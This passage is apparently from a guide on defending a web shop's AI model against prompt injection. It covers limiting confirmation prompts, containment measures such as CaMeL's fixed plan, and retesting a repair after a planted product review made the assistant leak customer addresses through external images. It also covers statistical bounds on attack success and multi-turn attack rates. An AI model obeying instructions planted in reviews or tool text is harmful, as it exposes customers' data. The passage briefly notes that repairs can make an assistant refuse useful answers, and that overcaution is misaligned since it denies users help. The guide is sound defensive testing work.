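Asking users for confirmation less often should help. A program that asks only when the recipient is new and the address came from outside text might interrupt the user a few times a week. The program should write the question itself, because the model may be repeating the attacker's explanation. The question should show the exact recipient and the message's contents. A user who sees that the address came from a kettle review has a fair chance of refusing.

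### Solving the problem and containing it

Google DeepMind's researchers write that even with CaMeL, prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved", and they mention the work of writing and maintaining rules as well as user fatigue. Fogel describes prompt injection as an unsolved problem in how models are built. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that there will ever be a complete fix.

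The evidence for containment is compatible with these statements, which are largely about whether a model can be made to tell instructions from data every time. Even PIPETTE's training didn't achieve that. Containment only requires making certain actions impossible, which the shop's ownership check and CaMeL's fixed plan both do.

These guarantees depend on correct code and cover only what the developers thought to forbid. Bad advice, slanted summaries and misuse of permitted actions remain possible. For example, a developer who can reasonably promise that the assistant won't send a customer's address to a stranger still can't promise that a dishonest review will never affect its answers.

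### Verifying a repair

Before the repair, the invented attack on the shop succeeded in 12 of 40 tries. The shop now blocks external images, and the tester needs to check whether this stopped the leak.

The tester can begin checking a repair like this without the model. They put a reply containing a picture from an outside site directly into the page and check whether the browser requests the picture. This is equivalent to testing a model that always follows the injected instructions. If the browser makes no request, the tester repeats the check everywhere else the shop displays the assistant's text, such as emails and staff tools.

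A repair that changes the model's behaviour needs many more tries. If the attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an attack fails in all 60 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. On a site where 1,000 customers a day encounter the review, that could mean 50 stolen addresses a day. The tester would need 300 tries without a success to lower this upper limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Each try should begin in a new conversation to keep the tries independent.

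The calculation applies only to the kind of attack tested. If all 60 tries use the same payload, they give little evidence about other payloads, so the tester should also vary the technique, the wording and where the text enters, such as a product title instead of a review. Work by He and colleagues suggests that varying the technique matters most.

Short tests can be misleading even with varied attacks. After 25 rounds, all of Deep and colleagues' prompt warnings and other model-based defences had begun to leak, but none had failed completely. The one that lasted longest failed in round 277, after more than 2,700 messages. Tests that use only single messages can also be misleading. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% over a longer conversation.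 Attacks on Amazon's Nova Micro succeeded more often with one message (64.9%) than over a conversation (30.9%). The attacker in these tests was the user, which makes them closer to jailbreaking, but a shop whose assistant holds long conversations should test both single messages and conversations.

The tester also needs to check normal use by asking the same ordinary questions before and after the repair. Some questions should involve genuine reviews that contain harmless instructions, to find out whether the assistant now ignores useful advice or refuses to answer. Small differences mean little here too. Qwen3-4B completed 60 of 97 ordinary jobs before PIPETTE's training and 63 after it, which is good evidence against a large loss but doesn't establish an improvement.

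The shop should keep all the tests and rerun them whenever its developers change the prompt, the tools or the model. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the shop also needs to run the tests on a regular schedule.
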